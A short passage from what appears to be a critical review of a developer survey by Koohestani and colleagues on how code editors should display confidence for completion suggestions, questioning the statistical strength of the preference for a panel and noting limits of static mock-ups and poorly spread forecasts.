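Of the 153 developers, 76 preferred the panel, 55 preferred the completion marker and 17 wanted neither, with five unaccounted for. Koohestani and colleagues call this a clear preference, but if developers had no preference between the two designs, a split at least as uneven as 76 to 55 would occur about 8% of the time. They also conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers. The survey couldn't test this because both mock-ups used colour, so the evidence comes from the designers and the five interviews.

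Static pictures can't show whether a signal helps developers find mistakes, or whether they would start to ignore it after a week. Good design also can't make up for poor forecasts. An editor that turns probabilities into colours has to choose cut-offs, just as a filter does, so if nearly all its forecasts are close to 26%, nearly every suggestion will be the same colour.
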